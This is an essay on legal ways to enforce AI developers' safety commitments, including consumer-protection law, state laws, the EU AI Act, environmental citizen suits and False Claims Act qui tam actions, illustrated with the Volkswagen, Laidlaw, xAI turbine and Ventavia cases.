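A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also break a law against deception. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, so falsely announcing that an external auditor has reviewed a model could be illegal even though nothing required the review. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of breaking its own privacy promises. Facebook settled by accepting an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. But only the FTC can sue under the act, and the president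 picks its chairman, so an administration that tolerates a company ignoring the Accord might also tolerate the misleading announcement. State attorneys general can enforce similar bans in state consumer laws, and in many states private customers can too.

SB 53 covers some of the same promises. If a large developer copies the Accord's commitments into its published framework, it must keep them, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. A materially false claim about how the developer manages catastrophic risk is a violation even if the framework never mentions the subject, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to leave the Accord out of its framework and say little about it in public.

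Federal guidance can become enforceable in a similar way. California and Illinois laws let state agencies designate federal standards, including guidance documents, that a developer may follow in place of certain state duties. A developer that chooses this option but doesn't meet the federal standard violates state law. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and in Illinois it must also require independent audits. The Accord isn't detailed enough to qualify, but more detailed guidance might.

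Customers can also set and enforce safety requirements by contract. A bank that buys access to a model, for example, can insist on a clause requiring the developer to keep an external auditor, and it can sue over a breach without asking any agency. But it would normally recover only its own losses, and it could agree to drop the clause in return for a discount. Federal agencies could put the same clause in their purchase contracts, but the executive would then decide whether to enforce it.

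Investors in companies that sell shares to the public can also sue over a materially false statement that cost them money, without permission from the securities regulator. Courts tend to dismiss claims about vague aspirations, such as a commitment to safety, so a false statement that the company hired an auditor by a given date is a better basis for a suit than the Accord's general language. A company can also protect itself by disclosing the danger. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who had read that would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the risk, though they could still object to a specific false statement about an audit.

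### Bills in Congress

Two Senate bills introduced in September 2025 would create binding federal duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program. It would ban the release of any system whose developer had not complied. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. If the program required the test, the developer in the skipped test example would clearly be breaking the law. But the bill gives private people no right to sue, so if the attorney general sent the developer a letter like the ones Apple and Google received about TikTok, no outsider could collect the penalty.

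The AI LEAD Act, from Richard Durbin and Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people and the federal and state attorneys general sue developers over defects. The executive could not block private suits. But private plaintiffs could sue only after harm had occurred, so they could not use the act to demand a test before a release. It might still deter a developer that expected large claims.

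Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. Both will expire unless it passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, although their sponsors can reintroduce them.

### The European Commission as an outside enforcer

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. Its heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, if they pose what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. A developer that ran no evaluation would break the act regardless of what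 its own framework promised.

Only the Commission can enforce these rules, which it does through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the largest fine would be about $300 million, a hundred times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

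Others can prompt the Commission to act. A downstream provider, a company that builds the model into its own product, has a right to file a reasoned complaint. It may know the model well, but it depends on the developer for access and may not want a dispute. Anyone else can complain to a national authority, which in some circumstances can ask the Commission to use its powers. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. But the Commission selects the experts and does not have to open a case when they raise an alert.

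This looks like the American position after *Heckler*. European courts have let the Commission set priorities among complaints about anticompetitive conduct, but they require it to give reasons for rejecting a complaint, and the complainant can challenge those reasons in court. The AI Act does not spell out an equivalent right for downstream providers. If the courts recognized one, the Commission would at least have to explain in writing why it refused to act, and a judge could review that explanation.

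The Commission's great advantage is its independence from any bargain between a company and the US government. It does not need the US attorney general's permission, and an American waiver is no defense under European law. But the US government can put pressure on it. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, a few days later than planned, after its trade commissioner reportedly objected. Trump responded the same day by threatening a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed Europe's digital rules, from entering the United States.

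The Google fine shows that the Commission will sometimes act despite such threats. An AI case might be harder, because the Commission could sincerely conclude that lower tariffs on European cars are worth more than a fine on one developer. It would then be agreeing not to enforce the rules without having colluded with the developer, and European citizens could do little about it. A developer with allies in the White House could then get lenient treatment from regulators in Brussels as well.

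### What happened with Volkswagen

The Volkswagen emissions case shows that a foreign government can enforce a rule when the company's home regulator has been lenient. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognized an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. About 8.5 million of these cars were in Europe and fewer than 600,000 in the United States. European law banned such software too. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that no European authority had looked for it before September 2015, although the Commission's own researchers had measured far higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. The inquiry found lax supervision but did not show that German officials had agreed to the fraud.

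The discovery began outside government, when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars in normal driving. The results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency investigated the finding for more than a year. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve its next year's models for sale.

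The United States responded much more harshly than Germany. Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to a US settlement of up to $14.7 billion, much of it to buy back or repair cars, and the next year it pleaded guilty to crimes and accepted $4.3 billion in penalties. Germany's motor transport authority ordered a recall but imposed no fine, and in December 2016 the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany for failing to apply penalties. German prosecutors did collect €1 billion in 2018.

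American regulators succeeded against Volkswagen because they controlled access to a market it wanted, and because anyone could rent a car and measure its emissions. The Commission also has some control over market access. It can order a model off the European market after release, but it cannot withhold approval beforehand, because the AI Act requires none for these models. Outsiders can test a released model and may find that it can carry out cyberattacks, but this does not show whether the developer tested for that before release. To find out, the Commission would have to demand the developer's records.

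A foreign enforcer also protects mainly its own territory. The American settlement didn't cover drivers in Germany, where about 260,000 owners shared €830 million under a separate settlement in 2020. The limit is worse for AI, because taking a polluting car off American roads cleans American air, but a model withdrawn from Europe could still help an attacker elsewhere break into a European hospital's computers. The Commission's order would reduce that danger only if the developer changed the model everywhere, which it might do if keeping separate versions cost too much.

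A German environmental group, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, eventually challenged the country's leniency in court. Germany's motor transport authority had approved a software update for Volkswagen cars that still weakened the exhaust cleaning in cold weather, and the group sued. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a group must be able to challenge the approval in court. A German court ruled for the group the following year, more than seven years after Volkswagen's confession.

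## Citizen suits

Deutsche Umwelthilfe had to win in the EU's highest court before it could challenge Germany's regulator. American environmental groups have been able to sue polluters directly for half a century. In a citizen suit, a private person sues to enforce a public rule, usually seeking an injunction and penalties paid to the treasury. Congress authorized such suits in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972, and later in most other major environmental statutes.

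### From the notice to the penalty

Under the Clean Air Act, "any person" can sue a company that breaks an emission standard. The Justice Department's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) sets out the procedure. The plaintiff sends a notice to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the state and the company, and then normally waits 60 days. During that time the company can fix the problem, or the federal or state government can sue. If either government is already "diligently prosecuting" a court case over the same standard, the plaintiff cannot bring a separate suit. Otherwise the plaintiff files the complaint and sends a copy to the EPA and the attorney general. The federal government may join the case at any time.

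If the plaintiff wins, the judge can order the company to comply, make it pay the plaintiff's lawyers and expert witnesses, and impose a penalty of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The penalty goes to the US Treasury, and the plaintiff receives no share. In the scheme that Becker and Stigler proposed, by contrast, the enforcer keeps the fine. A group that earns nothing from a larger penalty has less reason to chase trivial breaches, but it needs donations or volunteers until it wins. Some money can still reach advocacy groups indirectly. The political scientist Michael Greve argued in 1990 that they often settled cases in exchange for payments to environmental projects they favored, at the Treasury's expense.

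Citizen suits have worked best where companies must publish the evidence against themselves. A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a Clean Water Act permit that limits each pollutant. The factory must measure what it discharges and file the results in public reports. A company official certifies each report, and knowingly filing a false one is a crime. An outsider can count the violations by comparing the reports with the permit, and the company will struggle to dispute its own figures.

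Reports filed under air pollution rules can serve the same purpose. Two groups sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over its refinery and chemical complex in Baytown, Texas, relying heavily on the company's own emissions reports to the state. They won a $14.25 million penalty, which a federal appeals court upheld in December 2024.

### A prosecution arranged by the defendant

Because citizens cannot sue while a government is prosecuting, a company can try to avoid a citizen suit by finding a friendly government and asking it to prosecute. Laidlaw Environmental Services did this in South Carolina, as the Supreme Court's *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services* (2000) recounts.

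Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator with its own wastewater plant. Its permit limited how much mercury it could discharge into the North Tyger River, and Laidlaw exceeded the limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. In April 1992 Friends of the Earth and a local group sent notice that they would sue. Laidlaw's lawyer then asked the state's environmental agency to sue Laidlaw first, and the agency agreed. The lawyer drafted the agency's complaint, and Laidlaw paid the filing fee. On the last day of the 60-day wait before the groups could sue, the agency and Laidlaw settled for $100,000 and a promise that Laidlaw would make "every effort" to comply with its permit.

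The groups sued three days later anyway. Laidlaw argued that the state's case barred their suit, and the federal government filed a brief supporting the groups. The trial judge found that Laidlaw had asked the state to sue it in order to block the citizen suit. He let the citizen suit continue because the state had not prosecuted diligently. The state had settled without calculating or recovering the money Laidlaw saved by violating its permit.

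The judge later put that saving at $1,092,581. Laidlaw exceeded its mercury limit another 13 times after the groups sued, and in 1997 the judge imposed a penalty of $405,800, four times the state's settlement but only 37 percent of the saving. The penalty alone would have left Laidlaw with a profit from the violations, but the judge considered it sufficient because Laidlaw also faced large legal bills, including much of what the groups had spent.

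The judge did not have to decide why the state's officials had cooperated. But Laidlaw had left unusually clear evidence of its arrangement with the state. Courts generally presume that a government is prosecuting diligently, and plaintiffs who merely think a settlement is too small usually lose. A more careful company would agree to a larger penalty and let the agency write the complaint.

A company can also cite an old settlement as a defense. *GreenLatinos v. Suncor Energy (U.S.A.), Inc.* (Federico, 2026) concerned two refineries near Denver whose previous owners had signed consent decrees with the EPA in the early 2000s. Three environmental groups sued the present owner, Suncor, in August 2024, using its own filings under those decrees as evidence. A trial judge dismissed the case because the EPA and Colorado had issued a series of orders and notices to Suncor. The appeals court reversed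 the dismissal in August 2026. It held that government enforcement blocks a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act only if it is a court case, the government is still pursuing it, and it concerns the same standard. A consent decree that has "lain dormant for years" may not be enough to block a suit.

If Congress copied the Clean Air Act's wording into an AI law, the agency's letter in the skipped test example would not block a citizen suit, and neither would an order the agency issued without going to court. The Clean Water Act is more favorable to companies, because some penalties that an agency imposes itself can block a citizen suit for penalties.

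Federico described citizen suits as a backup for when the executive is "unable or unwilling" to enforce the law, and as a way to prompt government action. They might instead reduce government action if an agency leaves enforcement to private groups. The Suncor case shows how hard it is to tell which effect a suit has. The EPA and Colorado jointly accused the company of violations in June 2024, two months before the groups sued. The regulators may have been responding to the threat of a suit, but Colorado had been taking action against the refineries since at least 2020.

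### Injury without a visible victim

Laidlaw also argued that the groups had no standing, since the trial judge had found no proof of harm to the environment. The Supreme Court rejected this argument seven to two, holding that standing requires injury to the plaintiff, not to the river. One member of Friends of the Earth lived half a mile from the plant and wanted to fish and swim in the river as he had when he was a teenager, but stayed away because he feared the pollution. The Court considered his fear reasonable and counted his staying away as an injury. It also held that penalties paid to the Treasury benefit people like him by deterring further discharges.

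The Congressional Research Service's *The Pendulum Swings Back* called this a substantial retreat from the Court's decisions of the 1990s, which had all gone against environmental plaintiffs. The Federalist Society's *Standing on the Shoulders of SCRAP* criticized the majority for relying on the plaintiffs' subjective statements even though nobody had challenged the finding that there was no environmental harm.

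The most important of the earlier decisions is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A conservation group objected that the government was not reviewing how American-funded projects abroad affected endangered species. Two members had visited the habitats of the Nile crocodile and the Asian elephant, and said they hoped to return some day. The Court required an injury that was concrete, personal and either present or imminent, and a vague hope of travel did not qualify. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress cannot give standing to people whose only complaint is that the government is disobeying the law.

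The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a private company in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Court held that only the 1,853 people whose false alerts had been sent to lenders and other businesses could sue for damages over them. The others had faced a risk that never materialized. Justice Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who gets home safely after driving near a reckless driver. He also wrote that if a factory illegally polluted land in Maine, the landowner could sue but someone in Hawaii could not, even if Congress passed a law allowing it. People can still seek an injunction against a future harm that is imminent and substantial.

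In the skipped test example, most people are in the position of the Hawaiian. Suppose a hospital fears that criminals will use the untested model to break into its computers. It will be harmed only if the model can carry out such an attack and someone uses it to attack this hospital and succeeds. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court refused standing to lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance because the harm depended on a similar series of uncertain events, even though they had spent money to avoid being surveilled. Laidlaw's neighbor had a stronger claim because everyone knew there was mercury in the river. The hospital can't point to a similar known danger, because its complaint is that the developer never ran the test that would show whether the model is dangerous.

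Some plaintiffs would have a better chance in federal court:

- A rival developer that paid for its own test could argue that the cheat gained an unfair advantage. But it may have skipped tests too, or want the same favor from the agency.
- A business that paid for a model on the understanding that the developer had tested it could claim that it overpaid.
- If the law required developers to publish test results, a research group that needed them could sue over the missing information. The Court accepted a similar claim from voters in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), but since *TransUnion* many lower courts have also required proof that the missing information caused some further harm.

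A state legislature has more freedom than Congress to authorize citizen suits, because the Constitution's injury requirement binds only federal courts. Each state sets its own rules on who may sue in its courts, and some are much more permissive than the federal rule.

Even a plaintiff with standing could sue too late. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that citizens cannot sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that are wholly in the past. They must allege in good faith that the violation is continuing or likely to recur. A company that complies during the 60-day wait may therefore avoid a suit. In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let citizens sue over past violations if the company has repeated them. But a developer that omitted one test before one release could argue that its only violation ended on release day. Legislators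 could address this by prohibiting developers from offering an untested model to the public, so that the violation continues every day the model remains available.

### xAI's turbines

A lawsuit against an AI developer is now testing whether the executive branch can veto a citizen suit. xAI powers its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would not need air permits. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than twelve months.

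The NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later, on April 14. Its *Complaint* alleges that xAI and a subsidiary were running at least 27 turbines without permits. The turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The nearest homes are half a mile away, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the organizations representing the NAACP. Earthjustice also says the EPA had ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run.

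In June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and then to dismiss the suit. The federal government had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private company to argue for dismissal, according to *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* reported that the EPA at first said it was not a party to the dispute. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, joined the request in July (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*).

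The department submitted a statement from a military official, who said that xAI's model, Grok, is one of only three models suitable for critical operations on the government's secret and top-secret networks. The official credited Grok with helping American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during one operation. But the department also argued that the court should not weigh these reasons, because the government's right to dismiss was absolute. Under that theory, a judge would have little opportunity to ask whether an administration had ended a case to protect national security or to help a donor.

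The legal argument has some force. The penalties go to the Treasury, so the NAACP is in a sense collecting the government's money over the government's objection. In *Gwaltney* the Supreme Court imagined an agency that waives penalties in exchange for better pollution equipment than the law requires. If citizens could collect those penalties later, the agency could no longer offer that deal. Justice Kennedy noted in *Laidlaw* that private suits for public fines raise difficult questions about the president's constitutional powers, and the Court left those questions open.

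The statute's wording favors the NAACP. Congress specified that a government can displace a citizen suit by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently. The government would rarely need to do that if it could have the citizen suit dismissed.

Judge Debra Brown ruled for the NAACP twice in October. On October 19 she let the government join the case but not dismiss it, writing that no "fairly possible" reading of the act lets it dismiss the suit, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Four days later the government filed a claim against the NAACP and asked Brown to declare that the suit cannot proceed "against the objection of the United States", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

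On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case. According to Stan, she held that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind her. She also rejected the argument that citizen suits usurp executive power, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, noted that she confirmed the NAACP's right to sue under the act.

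These rulings let the case go forward but do not decide whether xAI broke the law, and they may not survive an appeal. Appeals from Mississippi go to the Fifth Circuit. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, several Fifth Circuit judges raised related objections to citizen suits when they dissented in the ExxonMobil case. One of them, Judge Edith Jones, wrote that the Clean Air Act allows citizen suits only with the government's consent. If higher courts agreed, citizen suits would be useless when the executive and the company have agreed not to enforce a rule.

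### Exemptions that leave nothing to enforce

The executive does not need to fight a citizen suit if it can lawfully lift the rule. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollutants for up to two years at a time. The president must determine that the technology to comply is unavailable and that the exemption serves national security. On July 17, 2025, President Trump used this power to exempt a group of chemical plants from rules on pollutants such as ethylene oxide, which causes cancer.

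While a valid exemption lasts, a plant can exceed the limits without breaking the law, so its neighbors cannot sue it for doing so. They can only challenge the exemption itself. Community groups did so in October 2025, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Donald Trump* lists the case as ongoing. The statute's two conditions give them an argument, since a plant that already has the equipment would struggle to claim that it does not exist. But they must persuade a judge to second-guess a president on national security, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own decisions.

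An AI law with a similar clause would let the executive replace the quiet letter in the skipped test example with a formal waiver, which would at least be public if the law required publication. A legislature that wanted to keep an emergency exemption could limit it to a few weeks, require written findings about each model, and let anyone who could sue the developer challenge the waiver.

### A citizen suit for AI

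An AI law could create a version of the discharge report by requiring developers to file a signed public statement before each release that lists each required test, when it was run and who ran it. The detailed results could stay confidential. Anyone could then see if a required test, such as the one for cyberattacks, was missing, and an executive who signed a false statement would risk prosecution. The summaries that California's SB 53 requires are a start, but each developer's own framework largely determines what they must contain.

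Citizen suits over AI would need a much faster timetable than environmental ones, which generally require 60 days' notice before suing. That wait is tolerable when a factory has been polluting a river for years, but a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon. The Clean Air Act already waives the wait for some violations involving hazardous pollutants, and an AI law could do the same when a developer skips a required test. If developers had to file their statements 30 days before release, a plaintiff would have time to ask a judge to block the release. Judges rarely grant emergency orders without strong evidence of harm, so the law would need to make a missing statement sufficient grounds for one.

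A state law would be less vulnerable than a federal one to the two main constitutional objections. State courts do not have to apply *Lujan* and *TransUnion*, and the president's power over enforcement covers only federal law. Congress could still preempt the state law, and a state constitution might give the state's attorney general a similar claim to control enforcement. In a federal law, Congress could authorize injunctions separately from penalties, so that private people might still be able to stop a release even if courts decided that they may not collect fines for the Treasury.

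### The case against private suits

Legislatures have so far been unwilling to do any of this. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, urged states to keep it that way. Goldberg and Hansen, who both work at a law firm that defends companies, argue that private lawyers pursue whatever pays, including technical violations that hurt nobody, and that companies settle even weak cases because fighting them costs too much.

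Goldberg and Hansen's main example is an Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, which lets people collect at least $1,000 for a violation. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that plaintiffs do not have to show actual harm. Illinois had 9 cases under the law in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after and more than 200 in the year after that. The hamburger chain White Castle faced possible damages of $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees. They also cite a finding that plaintiffs in these class actions received $506 on average and their lawyers $11.5 million. That is misleading because it compares one person's payment with the lawyers' fee for representing a whole class, which may have thousands of members.

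Litigation did surge in Illinois, but plaintiffs there could sue for damages, and White Castle's total was so large because each scan counted as a separate violation. In an environmental citizen suit, the plaintiffs get no damages and their lawyers get a reasonable fee. In 2024, Illinois limited each person to a single recovery, which showed that a legislature can shrink such totals without abolishing private suits. The Illinois law has also produced results that no public agency had. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to sue Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database from billions of online photographs. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to the database to most private companies in the United States.

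Goldberg and Hansen prefer regulators that investigate first and give companies a chance to correct mistakes. California's attorney general reported that 75 percent of companies warned and given this chance under the state's privacy law came into compliance. A notice period before a citizen suit gives companies a similar chance, though it would be shorter for AI, which needs a faster timetable. Goldberg and Hansen acknowledge that some attorneys general have brought questionable cases, but they do not consider what should happen when an attorney general refuses to bring a good case.

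Their most persuasive point is that deciding whether an AI developer complied can take a lot of technical work. A judge can easily tell whether a mercury reading exceeds the number in a permit, but would find it much harder to tell whether a test for cyberattacks was thorough enough. Developers could face years of litigation over methods on which experts disagree. A legislature could avoid most of these disputes by letting citizens sue only over a missing or false statement and leaving the quality of the tests to regulators or auditors. Such a law would cover a skipped test, but a developer could still get away with a weak one if the regulator accepted it.

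## Qui tam actions

In a qui tam action, a private person, called the relator, sues in the government's name over a wrong done to the government. Unlike a plaintiff in a citizen suit, the relator keeps part of what the company pays and does not have to show a personal injury. Most relators are current or former employees, so they often have inside evidence that an advocacy group would struggle to get.

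The main American qui tam law is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after suppliers cheated the Union army. It gives the executive branch much more control over private plaintiffs than the environmental statutes do. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, Willett (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that the act "deputizes private citizens" to sue, but that the claims "remain the Government's to control".

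### From the sealed complaint to the relator's share

A company violates the False Claims Act by knowingly submitting a false claim for federal money, or by knowingly making a false statement that is material to such a claim, meaning that it could affect the decision to pay. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge.

The relator files the complaint under seal, so that neither the public nor the company can see it, and gives the Justice Department a copy with the evidence. The department has 60 days to investigate, and judges often grant it much longer. It can then join the suit and take charge of it, or decline and let the relator continue alone. If it declines, it can still join later by showing good cause.

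A company found liable pays three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim, which was at least $14,000 in 2025. It also pays the relator's legal fees. The relator usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the department joined the case and 25 to 30 percent if it did not.

Suppose a federal agency pays a developer $10 million for a year's access to a model, in twelve monthly payments. To get the contract, the developer falsely certified that it had tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A court finds that the untested model was worth $4 million less than a tested one. The developer would owe three times that amount, plus a $20,000 penalty for each of the twelve payments, for a total of $12.24 million. The relator would get between $1.84 million and $3.06 million if the Justice Department ran the case, and between $3.06 million and $3.67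 million if the relator ran it. The Treasury would keep at least $8.57 million, more than twice what it lost.

The act mainly rewards people who have non-public information. A court must normally dismiss a suit that repeats allegations already made public through the news media or federal proceedings, unless the relator was an original source of the information or the government objects to the dismissal. A suit based only on comparing a developer's published safety framework with its published test results might therefore be dismissed.

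### Why relators have standing

In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former state employee accused his agency of billing the federal government for hours its staff had not worked on federal projects. The Supreme Court held that he had standing to sue, although the alleged fraud had cost him nothing. The False Claims Act transfers part of the government's claim to the relator, and someone who receives a claim can sue over the original owner's injury, as a debt collector can sue over a bill it has bought. His hope of a reward was not enough for standing, because a person who bets on a lawsuit has the same kind of interest in it. The Court also pointed to the long history of such suits in England and the early United States.

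This reasoning might help enforce AI rules, because the government can be injured without losing money. In 2010 a federal appeals court let a relator sue the clothing company Brooks Brothers for selling bow ties marked with expired patents. The court held that breaking the statute was itself an injury to the United States, and that Congress had assigned that injury to whoever sued. On this theory, Congress could let a relator sue over a skipped safety test without waiting for an attack. The Supreme Court has not endorsed the theory, and its later decision in *TransUnion* makes the theory less certain.

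The patent law's qui tam provision led to the over-enforcement that Landes and Posner had predicted. Relators received half of a fine of up to $500. After a court ruled in 2009 that the fine applied to each mismarked article, they filed hundreds of suits, many over expired patents that had misled nobody. Congress abolished the provision in 2011.

### When the government keeps paying

Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine is the closest precedent for a qui tam suit over a skipped safety test. In September 2020 Jackson joined Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the roughly 160 sites in Pfizer's clinical trial. She alleged that its staff falsified data, enrolled ineligible people and let workers see who had received a placebo. She called the FDA on September 25, less than three weeks into the job, and Ventavia fired her the same day. She sued in January 2021, and the Justice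 Department declined to join.

Her first obstacle was *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts clinic that employed unlicensed staff, and the teenager's parents sued over the clinic's bills to Medicaid. The Supreme Court agreed that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes a service but conceals a breach of an important requirement. But it set a demanding test for whether a requirement matters. If the government knows about a breach and pays in full anyway, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material.

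The trial judge applied this test in March 2023 in *United States of America ex rel. Brooks Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Truncale, 2023). He concluded that the alleged violations could not have been material, because the FDA had known of Jackson's allegations before it authorized the vaccine and the government had kept buying it. Jackson replied that the government might have kept paying for other reasons, such as dependence on the supplier, but the judge considered this speculation. He also had good reason to doubt that the violations changed the clinical trial's outcome, since Ventavia's sites had enrolled only about 3 percent of the participants.

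The contract was a separate problem because it expressly excluded the clinical trial from its scope. The government had agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses on the sole condition that the FDA authorize or approve the vaccine. An executive branch that doesn't want relators to sue over safety tests can therefore protect a company in advance by leaving the tests out of the contract.

An agency's statement can also lead a court to overturn a verdict against a company. Truncale relied on an earlier case in which a relator alleged that a manufacturer had secretly changed the design of its highway guardrails, causing accidents. The Federal Highway Administration issued a memorandum stating that the guardrails remained eligible for federal money. A jury still found for the relator, but the appeals court overturned the verdict because of the memorandum. It reasoned that the government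 has strong incentives to reject a product that might kill people, so the government's approval is good evidence that it wasn't defrauded.

That inference is sensible when officials are trying to protect the public, but not if they approved the product as a favor or wanted it badly enough to accept the danger. *Escobar* doesn't make continued payment conclusive, so a relator can try to show that officials had another motive. But the relator would need evidence of why the agency acted, which outsiders can rarely get.

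In 1986, Congress repealed a stricter version of this defense after it blocked worthwhile suits. Under that rule, in force since 1943, a relator could not sue at all if the government already had the information. The government's knowledge no longer bars a suit automatically, but since *Escobar* it can defeat a case on the evidence. Senator Charles Grassley, the main sponsor of the 1986 changes, has since introduced bills to limit the use of continued payment as a defense, but Congress has not passed them.

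### When the government ends the case

The court let Jackson rewrite her complaint to argue that fraud had induced the FDA's authorization. In March 2024 the Justice Department asked to join the suit in order to end it. The department argued that her claims were weak, that they conflicted with the government's public health policy, and that answering document requests would burden government agencies. The trial judge agreed, and Willett upheld the decision on November 13, 2026.

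The False Claims Act lets the government dismiss a suit over the relator's objection if the relator gets notice and a chance for a hearing. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a doctor had spent years pursuing a company that he said helped hospitals overcharge Medicare. The Justice Department declined to join the suit but later decided that it would cost the government more than it was worth. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the department could still join and have the suit dismissed, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States, ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources, Inc* (2023). The Court said judges should grant such requests in all but "the most exceptional cases", even if the relator argues credibly for continuing the suit.

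The executive's reasons for seeking dismissal can be purely political. The trial judge's 2024 decision in *United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (FindLaw) lists several examples. In 1998 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit that had merit, partly because the government thought more litigation over sales quotas would harm the citrus industry. In 2018 a judge dismissed a suit against the nuclear company TerraPower after the government said, among other things, that the case could damage future partnerships with private firms. An administration could easily make the same argument about an AI developer.

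The Constitution places some limit on these dismissals. *Polansky* left open when a dismissal might violate a relator's right to due process or equal protection, but a lower court had suggested that a violation would require an abuse of power that "shocks the conscience". A dismissal in exchange for a bribe might qualify. Jackson suspected improper motives but offered no evidence of them, and relators have little opportunity to look for such evidence. *The Dust Settles* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) reported that in April 2025 an appeals court upheld a dismissal even though the relator had been refused an evidentiary hearing.

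A later administration could in principle revive such a case. The judge barred Jackson from suing again over the alleged fraud but left the government free to sue. The act generally allows at least six years from the violation, so a later administration might still have time.

### Do relators usurp executive power?

The greater threat to the act is a constitutional challenge that would abolish qui tam suits even when the executive supports them. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, accused her employer and several related companies of giving Medicare false diagnoses to increase their payments. In 2024 a federal trial judge, Kathryn Mizelle, dismissed her suit on the following argument:

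1. The president must appoint the "Officers of the United States", with the Senate's consent. (Congress may provide a simpler process for lesser officers.)
2. An officer is someone who exercises significant authority under federal law and occupies a continuing position that the law has established.
3. Relators exercise significant authority, because they enforce federal law in court, as special prosecutors and members of the Federal Election Commission do.
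4. Relators occupy a continuing position, because an "office of relator" exists even when nobody fills it.
5. Nobody appointed Zafirov, so she could not sue for the United States.

Defenders of the act objected that Congress had passed similar laws soon after the Constitution took effect, when many of its framers were in government. Mizelle answered that a practice can be old and still be unconstitutional.

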